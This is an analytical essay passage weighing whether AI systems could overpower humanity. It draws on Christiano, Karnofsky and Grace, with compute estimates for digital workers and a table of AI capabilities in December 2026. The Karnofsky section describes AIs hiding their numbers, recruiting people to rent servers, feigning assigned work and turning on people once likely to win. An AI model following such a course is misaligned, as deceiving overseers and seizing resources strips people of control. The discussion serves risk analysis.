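The guide also estimates that a team with a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give the team the equivalent of 10 trillion dollars, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes as only a modest fraction of total output. He adds that a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold increase takes about 13 doublings, so governments would have 13 years to respond if the project doubled in size every year, but just over one year if it doubled every month.

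Another commenter thinks the requirement is too high. They argue that controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, might be enough. They add that a project could steal resources instead of producing them. Christiano replies that theft works only if the project is better at it than everyone else, and that governments are more likely to confiscate a dominant company's property than to lose their own. He thinks a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI seemed close.

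### Large numbers instead of superior ability

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. If AIs like this cooperated against humanity, he thinks they could win by having more workers and resources. He compares them to an enormous population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation through the internet.

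The numbers come from the difference between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Training takes so much computing that the same hardware can afterwards run a great many copies. If training takes *C* operations and one copy uses *r* operations per second, the number of copies that the same amount of computing can run for *T* seconds is

$$N=\frac{C}{rT}$$

In 2022, Karnofsky assumed a future AI that would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> per second to run. A year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the amount of computation used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. He compared this with a world working-age population of about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

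Current models have taken far less computing to train. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a *New York Times* estimate that GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives a slightly higher estimate, 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>, for a model that was probably Claude Mythos 5.

The amount of computation needed to run a copy is less certain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 used 100 to 600 billion operations for each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. It also converts tokens into human work in two ways. The first is based on the speed of human thought, which is equivalent to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second is based on the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used for a software task that would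 take a person an hour, which is equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day.

The table applies these costs to 10<sup>27</sup> operations and counts 250 working days in a year.

| Tokens for one day of human work | Worker-years at 100 billion operations per token | Worker-years at 600 billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | 167 million | 28 million |
| 800,000 | 50 million | 8 million |
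| 8 million | 5 million | 0.8 million |

Karnofsky's copies run day and night, so his 300 million would do about 1.4 billion worker-years at human speed. The current result is at most an eighth of that and could be less than a thousandth. It may still be too high, because GPT-6 Astra may need more computation per token than GPT-5, and chips usually do fewer useful operations per second when running a model than when training one.

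In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on the chips it used to serve its models, which were equivalent to about 480,000 Nvidia H100 processors. The 90% confidence interval was 400,000 to 300 million workers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that by the end of the year OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s for all purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this was 10–15% of the world's AI computing power. If every AI chip in the world had run models with the same computing power per worker, they could have supported roughly 170 to 250 million digital workers, with the same very wide uncertainty.

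These workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do, so they can't replace 170 million people. Karnofsky's threshold is still easier to check than most. It requires an AI that can do a skilled remote worker's whole job, which an employer could test with one copy. It also requires enough chips to run a very large number of copies, which analysts can estimate from sales and electricity use. Only the first condition was clearly unmet in December 2026, because agents still did much worse on messy office work than on software tasks that a program can grade.

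### What a large number of copies can't do

Adding workers speeds up a project only to the extent that they can work at the same time. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *N* workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

If a twentieth of the work is sequential, a hundred copies finish about 17 times faster than one copy, and a million copies only 20 times faster. The formula also assumes that the copies lose no time coordinating. Carlsmith thinks copies of one system might share information much better than human groups do. Karnofsky says little about how they would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to one another.

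Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *N* copies estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent advisers. This may be why Claudius's AI manager was too lenient as well. Shared errors would help anyone fighting the copies, because a trick that fools one of them will probably fool the rest.

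The copies also need somewhere to run. The hardware belongs to companies that want to use it for something else, and a few governments could reach most of it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Karnofsky expects AIs to get around this by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by appearing to still do their assigned work. He suggests that AIs could build up their numbers while behaving well, and turn on people only when they had a good chance of winning. This is plausible if people have already given AIs control of much of the economy. It is much harder for a small group of AIs that has to hide from the start, because a large computing centre uses a lot of electricity and somebody has to pay for it.

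Finally, most goals eventually require physical action. AIs could hire people, operate robots remotely or make money and buy what they need. But some scientific work requires laboratories and physical experiments, and advanced chips require factories that cost billions of dollars. A million extra copies of an AI can design a better factory, but they can't make its concrete set faster. This limit weakens as people automate more factories, vehicles and weapons.

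### How large the advantage would be

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, objects that the usual case for catastrophic risk never establishes how large AI's advantage would be. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* says that whether the argument succeeds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". The answer depends on how much AI there is, how much better it is than its rivals and how easily it can do damage.

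An AI's main rival is humanity with its best tools. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that an AI producing pictures on its own would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in late 2022, when new AI art programs had made people much faster. She accepts that an independent AI has some advantages over a person with tools, such as keeping the final goal in mind at every step and using its abilities without stopping to pick up a tool. But she thinks this delay matters mainly in quick, minor tasks. For example, people who are good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator.

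Like Vinding, Grace argues that human power comes mostly from society rather than from individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann on it. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann could not match such a project. Grace thinks a set of AIs that were together only slightly more capable than he was probably couldn't take over the world, but a set as capable as a million of today's civilisations probably could. The range between these extremes is enormous, and she knows of no argument that shows where AI will fall within it.

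Grace herself gives one of the best replies, which is that in some fields a small lead over the best individual is also a lead over everyone. If a few mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, then all of humanity working together can't solve it either. The first AI that can has surpassed the whole of society, even though it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. The mathematical results of 2026 look very much like this. Large engineering projects are different, because they consist mainly of many people doing work each can already do. Contests are also sensitive to small differences, because the stronger side can take whatever the weaker side loses.

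Another reply is that people's tools may not be good enough, or may not be on their side. A reader discussing Bostrom describes a match between Stockfish 5, rated 3290, and the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, who was helped by an older program rated about 3050. Stockfish won 3.5–0.5. The older program alone would have been expected to score about 0.8 points, so there is no sign that Naroditsky's help made up for the weaker tool. People would need tools about as good as the AI they were facing, and the best tools might be copies of that same AI. Karnofsky makes this point against the idea that rival companies' AIs would keep one another in check. If the AIs cooperated against people, the outcome would depend on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. This answers Grace only if AIs made by different companies share an interest in defeating people.

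Grace also compares AIs with corporations, which pursue goals, command far more resources than any person and haven't taken over the world. Yudkowsky answers that corporations make obvious mistakes for years, so their record is weak evidence about an efficient agent. That's a good answer for efficient agents, but today's AI agents make obvious mistakes too.

Her timeline may be the weakest part of her case. She describes a reassuring future in which AI does a tiny share of the world's thinking at first and takes several decades to reach most of it, so people gain long experience of dealing with its attempts to take power. But the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If that continued and the cost of a digital worker stayed the same, the 170 to 250 million digital workers of late 2025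 would become 5 billion in about three years. Costs have been falling too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon be running on cheap models. Cheap models are less capable, and growth this fast may not last, but people may have years rather than decades to gain that experience.

These replies show that the advantage could be large in some fields and could grow quickly, but none of them measures it. Grace shows that being cleverer than any one person doesn't guarantee that advantage. She concludes that catastrophic risk from AI is a reasonable concern but sees no way to become confident that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

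### Four goals in December 2026

In the first three rows of this table, the AI faces at most rivals and dishonest customers, but in the last row, people are trying to find it and switch it off.

| Goal | Human baseline | Abilities needed | How things stand in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a closed game | The best player, starting from an equal position without computer help | Guided search, good judgement of positions and, from a disadvantage, a model of the opponent's mistakes | AI is far ahead in chess and Go. People can still win with a large enough handicap, or by using a known blind spot. |
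| Outperforming a firm's managers | A competent manager with AI help, over at least a year | Handling vague instructions, noticing errors without an automatic check, resisting manipulation, and following and revising a plan for months | Nobody has shown this. Agents have run small shops at a profit with mostly cooperative customers, but none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. |
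| Making discoveries | Everyone who has worked on the problem | Finding new methods, checking them, choosing good questions and, in most sciences, running experiments | AI has surpassed people on many famous problems in mathematics. There is much less evidence where someone has to invent the question or wait for experiments. |
| Prevailing over organised opposition | Governments and companies with their own AI | Secrecy, hacking, recruiting helpers, keeping control of hardware, physical force, coordination and recovery from failed attempts | Nobody has shown this. AI can build working attacks on browsers and forecast about as well as professionals, but it is unreliable on long, messy tasks and depends on hardware that people control. |
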